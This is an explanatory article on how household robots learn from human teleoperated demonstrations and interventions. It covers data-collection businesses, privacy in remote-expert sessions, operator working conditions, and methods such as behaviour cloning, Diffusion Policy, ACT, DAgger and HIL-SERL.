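Flores is a senior robotic pilot at Encord, a San Francisco start-up that sells recordings to robotics companies. He can spend eight hours a day guiding robot arms as they pour a cup of coffee. The arms lift the pot, fill the mug and put the pot back, then he checks for spills, empties the mug by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. The Los Angeles Times found his colleagues in Encord's replica of an American home putting batteries and pens into a desk organiser, opening and closing fridge doors, and turning a tap on and off. Another operator plugged cables into a server rack all day.

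When Flores spills, he deletes the attempt. He told the newspaper that more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds make for bad data. He also varies the scene by moving the mug and changing the objects around the coffee maker, since a thousand identical pours would teach a robot about only one counter setup. Deleting the spills keeps the examples clean but leaves the robot with few examples of what to do after a spill.

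Encord charges clients up to $1,000 per hour of finished training data. That price has to cover the robot, the building and the discarded attempts as well as the operator's pay. The Los Angeles Times does not report what Flores or his colleagues earn. Encord's clients include the Toyota Research Institute and Weave, a company that already has laundry-folding robots in a few homes.

People in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines control Tutor Intelligence's 100 robot arms in Massachusetts. According to the same newspaper, China has more than 40 state-owned centres where hundreds of people record movements for robots. A reporter for Understanding AI watched men in headsets there control humanoids that were opening fridges, sweeping up rubbish and moving pillows.

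Filming housework requires even less equipment. Some companies pay gig workers to record themselves cooking dinner and doing laundry. In May 2026, the start-up Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free, with cleaners who wore cameras under the brims of their baseball caps. Understanding AI reports that Shift planned to sell the footage to robotics companies. The offer may have been a publicity stunt, but it suggests that someone thought the footage could be worth more than the cleaning.

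### How much data there is

Companies pay for all this because there is no free archive of robot movements comparable to the existing text that language models could start from. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text.

The open dataset ABC-130K has 3,500 hours of recordings, and HIW-500, which is also open, has about 500 hours from 12 homes. At Encord's top price of $1,000 an hour, buying that many hours would cost $3.5 million for the first and about $500,000 for the second. A site with 100 robots, each recording for eight hours a day, could match ABC-130K in less than a week if every minute were usable. The public datasets are therefore probably a poor guide to how much data the companies hold.

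The variety of homes matters as well as the number of hours recorded. Recordings from a dozen homes cover only a dozen kitchens, and the next customer's will be different. Encord's replica home can be rearranged, but it doesn't fill up with someone's post and laundry as a real one does. This is why robot makers want recordings from their customers.

### NEO's remote experts

1X has made remote guidance part of its product. In the company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised a humanoid that would fold laundry and tidy shelves, for $20,000 or $499 a month. For any chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot through it remotely.

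To schedule a session, the owner picks a time and a task, such as getting the house ready for dinner guests. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that an app also lets owners set the hours when operators may take control. At the scheduled time, the owner has to let the expert connect, by voice or on the phone. The rings in place of the robot's ears change colour until the expert disconnects. According to SMARTmania, the expert is a 1X employee working in the United States, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* places the operators at the company's Californian headquarters.

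The expert wears a headset that shows the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about the eye height of an adult. The robot also has four microphones. Owners who would rather not have a stranger steer NEO can do it themselves with their own headset.

The session completes the chore and also produces a demonstration. The expert's commands and the robot's camera images form the same kind of record that Flores makes in Hayward, but from a real kitchen. 1X uses the data to improve the general model that runs every NEO, so what an expert does in one home can change how robots behave in others. The company expects each robot to need less help the next time it does a similar chore.

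It is unclear how much NEO will do without an expert. The product page describes it as autonomous by default, and Jang and colleagues promise that from the first day it will open doors, fetch things and turn off lights. But 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has conceded that remote operators will do most of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post reports. OODA Loop notes that 1X has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous. NEO will not cook at first, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that it cannot pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things.

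None of the 2026 accounts describes a delivery to a customer. When its factory began full production in April, 1X (2026) announced that the first robots would go to its laboratory and to internal home testing, with customer shipments planned for later in the year. SMARTmania reports that employees took early units home. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO in American homes at the end of 2026, and the Los Angeles Times also described the first shipment as still to come. The sessions therefore remain untested with paying owners. Another company, the San Francisco cleaning service Gatsby, has already reached customers on a small scale. It recently had a humanoid clean an American home while an operator in Mexico steered it.

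1X also says that it sold out its first year's production, over 10,000 robots, in five days. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a refundable $200 deposit put these customers on a waiting list for an invitation to buy, with no promised date.

Even so, 1X is interested in homes because of how much data they could supply. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, the experts would record 10,000 hours every week, nearly three times the length of ABC-130K. That would take about 250 full-time experts. 1X plans to be able to build more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, and an hour a week on 100,000 robots would take 2,500. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to make its experts unnecessary, whether or not owners would like to keep them.

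### Privacy in a home with a taught robot

A home robot that learns from remote operators has to show them the home. In *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), TechRadar asked Kathleen McGee about this problem. McGee, a privacy lawyer and former head of the internet bureau of the New York Attorney General's office, pointed out that the data ranges from where people keep their dish soap to live video of their children. 1X, which makes Neo, gives owners privacy controls, but all of them have gaps.

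| What 1X says the owner can do | What remains |
|---|---|
| Schedule and approve each session | Whatever stands in front of the cameras is visible while it lasts |
| Have people in the picture blurred | Letters on the table stay readable, as SMARTmania points out |
| Mark rooms as off limits | The robot cannot clean those rooms |
| Refuse the use of data for training | A model that has already learned from the data is nearly impossible to undo, according to McGee |

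The accounts differ on the third control. Ynetnews describes a ban on entering under remote control, which would still let the robot clean a bathroom by itself, while SMARTmania describes a ban on entering at all.

1X says owners can refuse to share data without disabling NEO. The robot will sometimes send sensor data to the company's servers to complete a task, but 1X says it will not store that data there. TechRadar quotes the company's promise not to build profiles of owners or sell their data. Børnich has described a kind of social contract, in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to supply data so that the product can improve. According to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, he responded to critics who raised the loss of privacy by saying that the robot is "not for everyone".

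That reply is convincing for a buyer who lives alone, but less so for bystanders, people affected by a robot who neither own nor teach it. A child, a lodger or a dinner guest has not agreed to anything, and a guest may not know what the colour of the robot's ear rings means. The owner can have these people blurred, but has to think of doing so.

Robot vacuum cleaners provide a useful precedent. In 2020, development models of iRobot's Roomba took pictures in the homes of testers who had agreed to this. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some of them shared images in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the labelling contractor both called this a breach of contract. According to SMARTmania, the failure came from people who handled the images later, and consent forms and settings had no effect on what they did.

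1X uses its own staff, which shortens that chain, at least during sessions. This doesn't remove two risks McGee warned about: intruders might get at data owners consider private, and the authorities could demand it with a subpoena or search warrant. Børnich acknowledges that security breaches are always possible.

Most of these assurances come only from 1X. The press trial confirmed that people steer the robot, which the company had never hidden. TechRadar and SMARTmania repeat the promises about blurring, storage and sale but don't describe any outside test of them. The promises are also missing from 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which applied to pre-orders and which early customers had to accept. It covers names, payment details and website visits, and doesn't mention the robot's cameras or the expert sessions. 1X may add robot-specific terms at the time of sale, and it would help buyers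 to read them before paying the remaining $19,800.

It's hard to know how many people would accept a robot that learns from data in their home. When TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about one, 870 answered: 409 were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, 340 thought it sounded awful, 73 called it what they had always dreamed of, and 48 were happy with the idea. These were volunteers reacting to a one-line description, so the poll mainly shows that many people want the robot but are uneasy about how it learns.

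### Working conditions and wages

Flores, one of the operators, says the repetition can cause some discomfort, but he objects to the idea that the job is mindless and insists that it takes critical thinking. The job can be repetitive and still require thought, since an operator may plan a new arrangement of mugs and then pour coffee for the rest of the day.

A larger worry is that the jobs will move somewhere cheaper. Ulrik Hansen, a co-founder of Encord, plans a teleoperation centre in Hayward whose operators would learn where robots fail and step in. He told the Los Angeles Times that once the patterns are clear, the company can move this work to cheaper places abroad or in the Midwest. Cleaning and warehouse work used to have to be done on site, which protected it from competition with lower-paid workers overseas. Remote control weakens that protection, as Gatsby's operator in Mexico shows,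 even if the robots never become autonomous.

Operators are also producing data meant to train robots to replace them. Vineeth Velmurugan, Encord's head of robot learning, expects this data to help robots correct their own mistakes and do chores alone. Hansen responds that robots will still need people for the exceptions. That would preserve some jobs, but workers would be left with the tasks the robots cannot handle, much as Bainbridge found in process plants.

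Hansen, who sells the service, is offering a forecast that nobody can check yet. Reporters have confirmed the long, repetitive shifts and the use of operators abroad to move robots in the United States. Pay would be easier to check than the forecast if the companies published it.

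## Turning demonstrations into behaviour

Behaviour cloning treats learning from recordings as a prediction problem. Each moment of a recording supplies one example, which pairs a situation (camera images and joint angles) with the action the demonstrator took in it. Training adjusts the policy until its own actions in those situations come as close as possible to the demonstrator's. In the simplest version, it minimises

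L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ π(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ ‖²

N is the number of recorded situations, sᵢ is one of them, aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took there, and π(sᵢ; θ) is the action the policy would take. θ is the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training can change. The double bars denote the distance between the two actions, so L is the average squared distance over all the recordings. If the teacher moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the left and the policy would move it 1.7, that situation contributes 0.3², or 0.09. Some policies output probabilities instead of a single action, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that training then raises the probability of the actions people took.

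Nobody has to write a reward, and the robot doesn't have to move while it learns. But the formula does not measure whether the plate reaches the sink. A 3-millimetre error counts the same when the arm is moving through empty air as when its fingers are closing on the stem of a wine glass.

### Why small errors grow

A robot's mistakes change what it sees next, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one picture wrong without affecting the next. Suppose the robot's arm drifts a centimetre to the right on its way to a plate. The demonstrator's arm never went there, so no recording shows the table from that position or how to get back. The policy's next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and may take the arm somewhere even less familiar.

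Skipping a step can have the same effect. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entrant's report on the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics contest, gives the example of a robot that has to open a fridge with both hands full. The demonstrators worked in an order that avoided this, so the policy has no demonstration to copy.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage this can do in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task takes T steps and each step that goes wrong costs one point. Let ε be the policy's error rate, meaning the chance that it picks the wrong action in a situation the demonstrator would have reached, averaged over the T steps. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from a slip and loses a point at every remaining step. A slip therefore costs most if it comes at the very start. If the whole risk falls on the first step, the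 chance of a slip there is εT and the cost is T points, so the expected extra cost is

εT × T = εT²

Ross and Bagnell proved an upper bound on the extra points a robot can expect to lose when its errors compound. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the worst case is a 10 per cent chance of losing all 100 points, an expected loss of 10. If errors did not compound, each would lose the robot one point, and the expected loss would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected loss without compounding, but quadruples the bound.

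Many mistakes are less serious than the bound assumes. A gripper that is a centimetre off may still close on the plate, though some mistakes, such as dropping a glass on the floor, can't be undone. But 100 steps is very few. A robot that chooses a new action 30 times a second makes about 500 choices in 17 seconds, and with an error rate of 0.001 it would make them all without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time.

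Policies that choose one action at a time do badly in practice. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain behaviour cloning of this kind succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks. Five refined versions had success rates between 0.8 and 9.8 per cent.

### When demonstrators do it differently

Minimising squared error causes another problem when people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose a water jug stands between the arm and a plate. In half the recordings the teacher steers 10 centimetres to the left of the jug, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. If the policy steers x centimetres to the right, its average squared error is

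½(x − 10)² + ½(x + 10)² = x² + 100

The error is smallest when x is 0, so the policy that minimises it drives the arm straight into the jug. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because their average would still be in the middle.

Diffusion Policy, which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids averaging the demonstrations by learning the range of movements demonstrators make and then picking one. During training, the software adds random noise to a recorded sequence of movements, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To act, the robot starts with a sequence of pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the camera images, until a plausible movement is left. The robot passes the jug on the left or the right, depending on the random starting noise, and seldom goes through the middle because no demonstrator did.

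If the robot picked each small movement separately, it might choose left now and right a thirtieth of a second later. Diffusion Policy therefore generates a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, so that the robot keeps to one route for at least the length of the sequence.

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) also predicts chunks. Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for a two-armed robot, using 50 demonstrations per task. Chunks alone don't prevent averaging, because the average of a path on the left and a path on the right still runs into the jug. During training, a second network therefore condenses each recorded sequence into a short code describing how the person did the task. The main network receives this code as an extra input, so it can learn both routes without blending them. When the robot runs alone, there is no recording to condense, so the software sets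 the code to zero, which normally gives one typical way of doing the task. This may work less well if both routes are equally common, since zero could then fall between their codes.

Chunks also reduce the number of decisions. An ACT policy that predicts 100 movements at a time makes about five decisions in 17 seconds instead of 500. But at 30 movements a second, it then acts for 3.3 seconds without a new observation. If someone moves the plate during that time, the arm reaches for the plate's old position. A common compromise, which *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes, is to carry out only the beginning of each chunk before observing again and generating a new one.

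Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, examined why chunks of actions help so much. They scripted simulated demonstrators that behave somewhat like people, varying their route and speed, following smooth plans and occasionally correcting a mistake. Because the scripts can produce unlimited examples, a shortage of data could not explain any failure. On both tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that planned 25 actions at a time worked.

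Park and Levine trained a policy that decided at every step from a view of the scene up to nine steps old. It did not do as well as the policy with chunks, but it still performed well, which it should not have done if the benefit came only from making fewer decisions. Another explanation is that people act on plans that the current picture doesn't show. A hand halfway between a plate and a glass could be on its way to either. When Park and Levine had their scripted demonstrators make a new plan at every step, so that there was no hidden plan to miss, the gap narrowed but did not close, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

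Letting the policy see the last few moments, which could help reveal the plan, made the robot perform worse, even though the policy's predictions on the recordings improved. This may be because the policy learns to repeat its previous action, which is nearly always close to correct in a smooth recording. Park and Levine also rescaled a policy's inputs without changing the information in them, and found that prediction errors stayed almost identical while success rates differed a great deal. The scripted demonstrators only imitate people, but the result is a good reason to judge a policy by running it rather than by its prediction errors.

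### Starting from a pretrained model

ACT and Diffusion Policy usually learn each task almost from scratch, whereas a vision-language-action model has already learned from other data. It takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers typically start with a network trained on pictures and text, attach a smaller network called the action expert to produce the movements, and pretrain the model on recordings from many robots doing many tasks. To teach it a new task, a user fine-tunes it, which means training the pretrained model further on demonstrations of that task. The objective is still to reproduce what demonstrators did, and the action expert often generates chunks from noise, much as Diffusion Policy does.

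One such model is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 4 billion weights, about 700 million of them in the action expert. The paper *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation, or doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, as the biggest challenge in robotics. Pretraining is supposed to help. A model that has seen plates in many kitchens shouldn't have to learn what a plate looks like from one owner's dozen demonstrations.

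### How many demonstrations a task takes

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested how much pretraining helps, using a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The arm had to put a green felt ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One operator recorded the demonstrations by moving a matching arm that the robot copied. Cowling then trained four kinds of policy on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. Two of the four, π0.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA, were pretrained vision-language-action models. Cowling tested every trained policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls, with 30 seconds for each attempt.

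| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 25 of 50 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 30 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 12 of 30 |

With 12 demonstrations, ACT always moved but usually closed its gripper beside the ball, getting the ball between its fingers in only 6 of 60 attempts. The pretrained π0.5 did so in 27 of 40. With 25 or 50 demonstrations, ACT reached the ball more often than not but frequently lost it, and with 100 or more it delivered nearly every ball. Most of π0.5's remaining failures occurred during the grasp, after it had reached the ball.

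Pretraining therefore clearly helped when there were few demonstrations. It is much less certain that ACT is better with 100 or more. The difference between 37 and 30 successes could be chance, and π0.5 had to work in dimmer light. Cowling also gave every policy the same amount of training regardless of the number of demonstrations, so the policies with 200 trained on each one far less often. Longer training might have improved π0.5's results.

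The choice of fine-tuning method affected Cowling's results with π0.5 more than the amount of data did. The figures in the table come from retraining the whole action expert, which succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts. A method that needs less computation, because it adjusts only 0.07 per cent of the model's weights, succeeded in 4 of 110. Anyone who had tried only that method would have concluded that the model does not work on this arm.

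The study also suggests that a short demonstration of a trained policy proves little. When Cowling ran the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements, the two scores differed by two successes on average.

A hundred demonstrations of this task contain about 28 minutes of movement but take longer to record. In *PAIR* (2026), a project in which a household robot operates appliances, one operator spent about 100 hours, including failed and repeated attempts, recording 340 demonstrations with 5.7 hours of movement. At that ratio, recording 28 minutes of movement would take a full working day, and few owners would spend that long teaching a robot to put one ball in one basket. However, moving a ball is presumably easier to demonstrate than operating an appliance.

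A policy needs fewer demonstrations when it has less to learn. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Demonstration for Humanoid Robots via Feature-Level Perception*, Rayati, Beigy and colleagues (2026) used ready-made software to extract the teacher's joint positions and the locations of objects from video, so the policy didn't have to learn to do this. In simulation, a small humanoid picked up and placed objects successfully 78 per cent of the time after 16 demonstrations and 86 per cent after 100. This approach depends on the software recognising the relevant objects, which is harder in a cluttered kitchen.

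### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Cowling's robot only had to find balls within the area the demonstrations covered. A home robot also has to work in rooms where nobody has recorded demonstrations. Figure, the humanoid-robot company, tested this with Helix 2.5, a model it announced in September 2026.

The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a humanoid at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) sets out the rules. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. A folded towel's four corners had to be within about an inch of one another. On a made bed, the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to be in the top third of the bed, and the fabric had to be smooth. Partly completed tasks earned no credit, and a trial failed if a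 person had to intervene for safety.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent. For comparison, Figure trained a second model with the same design and task demonstrations but without pretraining. That model succeeded in 9 per cent of trials. (Alexander Levi, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 8.3 per cent.) Infobae reports that the scorers did not know which model they were judging.

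Figure calls the result "zero-shot", a term that usually means doing something without any examples of it. Here it applies to the homes and objects. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* points out that the robots had learned these tasks from demonstrations elsewhere. The test is therefore evidence that a robot can do a learned chore in a new home, which is very useful to a manufacturer, but not that an owner could ask for a chore nobody has taught the robot.

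The pretraining data, which Figure calls Index, came from people going about everyday activities. Levi reports that more than 86,000 people take part each week, filming themselves with a phone app or wearable cameras, and that 35 minutes of new video arrive every second. If these company figures are right, Index gains about 2,100 hours of video every hour, and would match the 3,500 hours of robot recordings in the open dataset ABC-130K in less than two hours. The footage doesn't include robot actions, so the model still needs demonstrations of each task that fit the robot's body.

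Physical Intelligence pretrained models on robot data and added human recordings only during fine-tuning. With little or no pretraining, the models represented similar actions by people and robots quite differently, but pretraining on large and varied robot data made these representations much more similar. Figure started with human behaviour and added robot data later. So human recordings can apparently help at either stage, but these experiments do not show which order works better.

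The gap between 9 and 56 per cent is far too large to be chance, and since only the pretraining changed, it is fairly clear that this caused the improvement. But Figure designed the test, chose the tasks and reported the results itself. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the results have not been independently peer reviewed. Cowling's study is an outside test of a similar kind of model, but it used a far simpler task in one place, so it cannot confirm that Helix 2.5 works in new homes.

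A success rate of 56 per cent is also low for a chore. If the robot had that chance at each of the three tasks, independently of the others, it would complete all three about 18 per cent of the time. The owner would have to check its work every day. Figure itself says that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

### Slow and careless demonstrations

Behaviour cloning copies a demonstrator's faults along with their skill. Cowling's operator tended to pause before moving, and the median recording began with 2.8 seconds of stillness. Diffusion Policy learned to copy the pause, and the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings and retrained the policy, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts. The table above shows the retrained policy's results. SmolVLA was trained on the uncut recordings and failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts.

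A policy that sits still at the start is correctly predicting the recordings, which begin with a pause. The picture doesn't change while the arm is still, so the policy keeps predicting a pause and never starts moving. How far ahead a policy plans doesn't fully explain whether it freezes. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, which did freeze, planned about 1.6 seconds ahead, less than the usual pause, while ACT planned 3.3 seconds ahead and always started. But π0.5 also planned less than two seconds ahead and never froze.

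*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* found a similar problem at the end of recordings, where operators had kept moving after finishing the task. It links this to the robot later doing steps in the wrong order.

The standard reference on differences between operators is *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a 2021 study by Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues. Its robomimic datasets contain simulated tasks that several people performed by teleoperation, and the researchers labelled the operators by skill. The study found that demonstration quality affects how well the resulting policy works, and that a policy's prediction error is a poor guide to whether it will succeed.

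*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) used these recordings to work out how much less useful poorer demonstrations are. On a simulated task called Square, with a limit of 25 seconds per attempt, a policy that learned from the two operators in the "Worse" group needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations to match one that learned from the two "Better" operators. When the limit was 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. Most of the difference therefore arose because the robot learned to be slow from the slower operators.

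A company buying recordings would save money by hiring the slower operators only if it paid them less than a third of the others' hourly rate, because they also took longer over each demonstration. In a home, slowness may matter much less. An older person who steers the robot cautiously may end up with a cautious robot, which could be what they want when it works near fragile things such as glasses.

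Real mistakes are harder to tolerate, because a policy that samples from what demonstrators did will also reproduce their errors about as often as they made them. If one recording in ten shows a spill, the robot may learn to spill one time in ten.

Companies and researchers therefore try to select the recordings that help. According to Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, the company removed slow, missed or failed demonstrations when training its package-handling robots. Newer methods estimate how recordings affect performance. CUPID (2025) has a trained robot attempt the task, then estimates whether giving each demonstration more weight in training would have made those attempts more or less successful. DataMIL (2026) fits a statistical model to predict how well a policy would perform if trained on a given selection of recordings, then uses it to choose the most helpful ones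 from a large collection.

When operators delete every failed attempt, as Flores does with his coffee spills, the robot has few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Figure therefore kept demonstrations in which the operator made a mistake and corrected it. But these demonstrations only cover mistakes that people happened to make, and a robot that has learned to clear a table will make others too.

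## Taking over and correcting a running robot

To collect examples of recovery from a robot's own mistakes, someone has to let the robot make them. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the standard algorithm for doing this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
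2. Let the robot run the policy, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the teacher repeatedly judges whether the robot's action was right and, if it wasn't, says what the right action would have been. If the arm drifts a centimetre to the right of a plate, the teacher labels that position with a move back to the left. After a few rounds, the data covers positions that the robot's arm reaches but no demonstrator's arm did.

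For plain behaviour cloning, the bound on the expected extra cost of a task with T steps was εT². Ross and colleagues showed that a policy's expected extra cost is also at most

uTε

Here ε is the policy's error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the teacher then handles the rest of the task. If the robot does the first part of a task and the teacher finishes it, moving the handover one step later adds one decision by the robot. That decision is wrong with an average probability of ε, and a wrong decision worsens the result by at most u. Shifting the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such moves, so the total is at most uTε.

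With an error rate ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, behaviour cloning had a bound of 10 points. If the teacher could repair any slip with a loss of 5 points, DAgger's bound is 0.5 points, and doubling the length of the task only doubles it. The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because its policy must also learn to cope with its own mistakes and so probably has a higher ε.

The bound helps only if the teacher could recover from a mistake within a few steps. No teacher can undo a broken glass, so in that case u is as large as the number of steps left and the bound does not improve. The proof that DAgger finds a good policy also assumes that the training error has a single lowest point, like a bowl, which is not generally true of neural networks, and it requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with u times T. For a modern robot, the result explains why labelling the robot's mistakes helps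 but guarantees very little.

### Letting the teacher decide when to step in

Even a 17-second attempt can need about 500 labels. A computer program supplied the labels in one of the two video games on which Ross and colleagues tried DAgger. A person would find this much labeling exhausting and would do it poorly.

In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues explain that people steer by watching the effects of their actions. A teacher who moves a joystick while the policy controls the robot sees no effect. In another version of DAgger, control switches at random between teacher and policy, which makes the robot seem slow to respond and can lead people to overcorrect. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people also act partly from memory, so a teacher may give different labels for the same picture.

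In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the robot runs its policy until the teacher sees trouble coming. The teacher then takes full control, steers the robot back to safety, and hands control back. Only the teacher's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The test used only five arrangements of obstacles, and Kelly and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster, whereas DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time.

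### A cup about to fall

Suppose a robot that makes 50 decisions a second picks up a cup too close to the rim and carries it towards the sink. The cup begins to tilt at second 4. The teacher takes over at second 5, sets the cup down, grips it lower and hands control back at second 9. The robot reaches the sink at second 15.

HG-DAgger keeps the 4 seconds of repair, which make 200 examples, and discards the other 11 seconds. The early examples show what to do with a tilting cup, and the later ones show how to grip a cup standing on the table. Nothing in the data marks the grip near the rim as a mistake, because behaviour cloning uses only examples to copy. The robot may therefore learn to rescue a tilting cup before it learns to avoid causing the tilt.

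### Combining takeovers with trial and error

Reinforcement learning can use the seconds of data that HG-DAgger discards. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system that does this on physical robot arms. They first train a classifier to recognise from camera images whether the task is finished, which takes about five minutes of data collection. The robot earns a point when the classifier detects success and nothing otherwise. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then practises while a person watches and steers it with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or into trouble.

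The software keeps one store of demonstrations and another of everything that happens during practice. When a person takes over, their actions go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice store. Each learning step draws half its examples from each store, so a few minutes of human steering influence learning much more than their length would suggest.

A network learns from these examples to estimate how much reward will follow each action, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose every second of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. A firm grip that gets the cup to the sink in 10 seconds is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The grip near the rim, followed by the teacher's repair, takes 15 seconds and is worth 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. The robot can therefore learn to prefer the firm grip, although both attempts succeeded and nobody labelled either grip.

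The teacher's help also distorts the estimate, because without the takeover the cup would have fallen and the grip near the rim would have had no value. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that complete the task, because these make the estimates too optimistic and can destabilise learning, especially early on. In their experience the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it alone.

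In a comparison of HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, both methods had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers. The success rates below come from 100 test attempts per task.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a computer memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
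| Passing an object from one arm to the other | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Threading a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Across all 12 individual tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded every time, while imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average. For two tasks takeovers were impractical, so the imitation method was plain behaviour cloning. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation.

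Luo and colleagues then replaced the takeovers with 200 demonstrations. The robot inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of attempts and never succeeded with the dashboard part. But it flipped an object in a pan every time, so some tasks don't need takeovers. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, it failed at all three tasks.

These are very good results for a workshop that needs one operation done thousands of times. They are less encouraging for a home, because each policy does a single task and someone has to supervise the practice. At two hours per task, an owner with 20 chores would spend 40 hours supervising the robot.

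HIL-SERL has since become a standard point of comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations and also uses corrections from a 3D mouse, but it shapes the reward estimates around the actions people chose, to get more out of each correction. It covers five physical tasks, including long ones with soft objects. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes earlier systems of this kind for using reinforcement learning to learn a whole task instead of splitting it into stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in the camera images.

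### Practice for a pretrained model

Physical Intelligence combined takeovers and practice in π∗0.6, a successor to its vision-language-action model π0.5. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), two-armed robots folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes for a factory and made espresso. After learning a task from demonstrations, the robot practises it, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert operator who can take over. People record whether each attempt succeeded.

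A second network, called the value function, learns from these attempts to estimate how much longer the task will take, with a failure counting as a very long time. The software uses the estimates to score each moment of the robot's own practice by looking one second ahead. Say that just before the cup tilts, the value function expects the task to take another 6 seconds. A second later, with the cup tilting, it expects 10. The score for the movement in between is

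6 − 10 − 1 = −5

because a second has passed and the end is 4 seconds further away. A second in which everything goes as expected scores zero. The grip near the rim gets a low score only after the value function has learned that such grips lead to delays. Until then the blame falls on the carrying, which wasn't the original mistake.

Amin and colleagues generally set the cut-off so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own practice counts as good. They count everything the operator does during a takeover as good without scoring it, because they assume experts always correct well. The model trains on both good and bad moments, with the "good" or "bad" label as an extra input. When the robot works alone, the software sets that input to "good".

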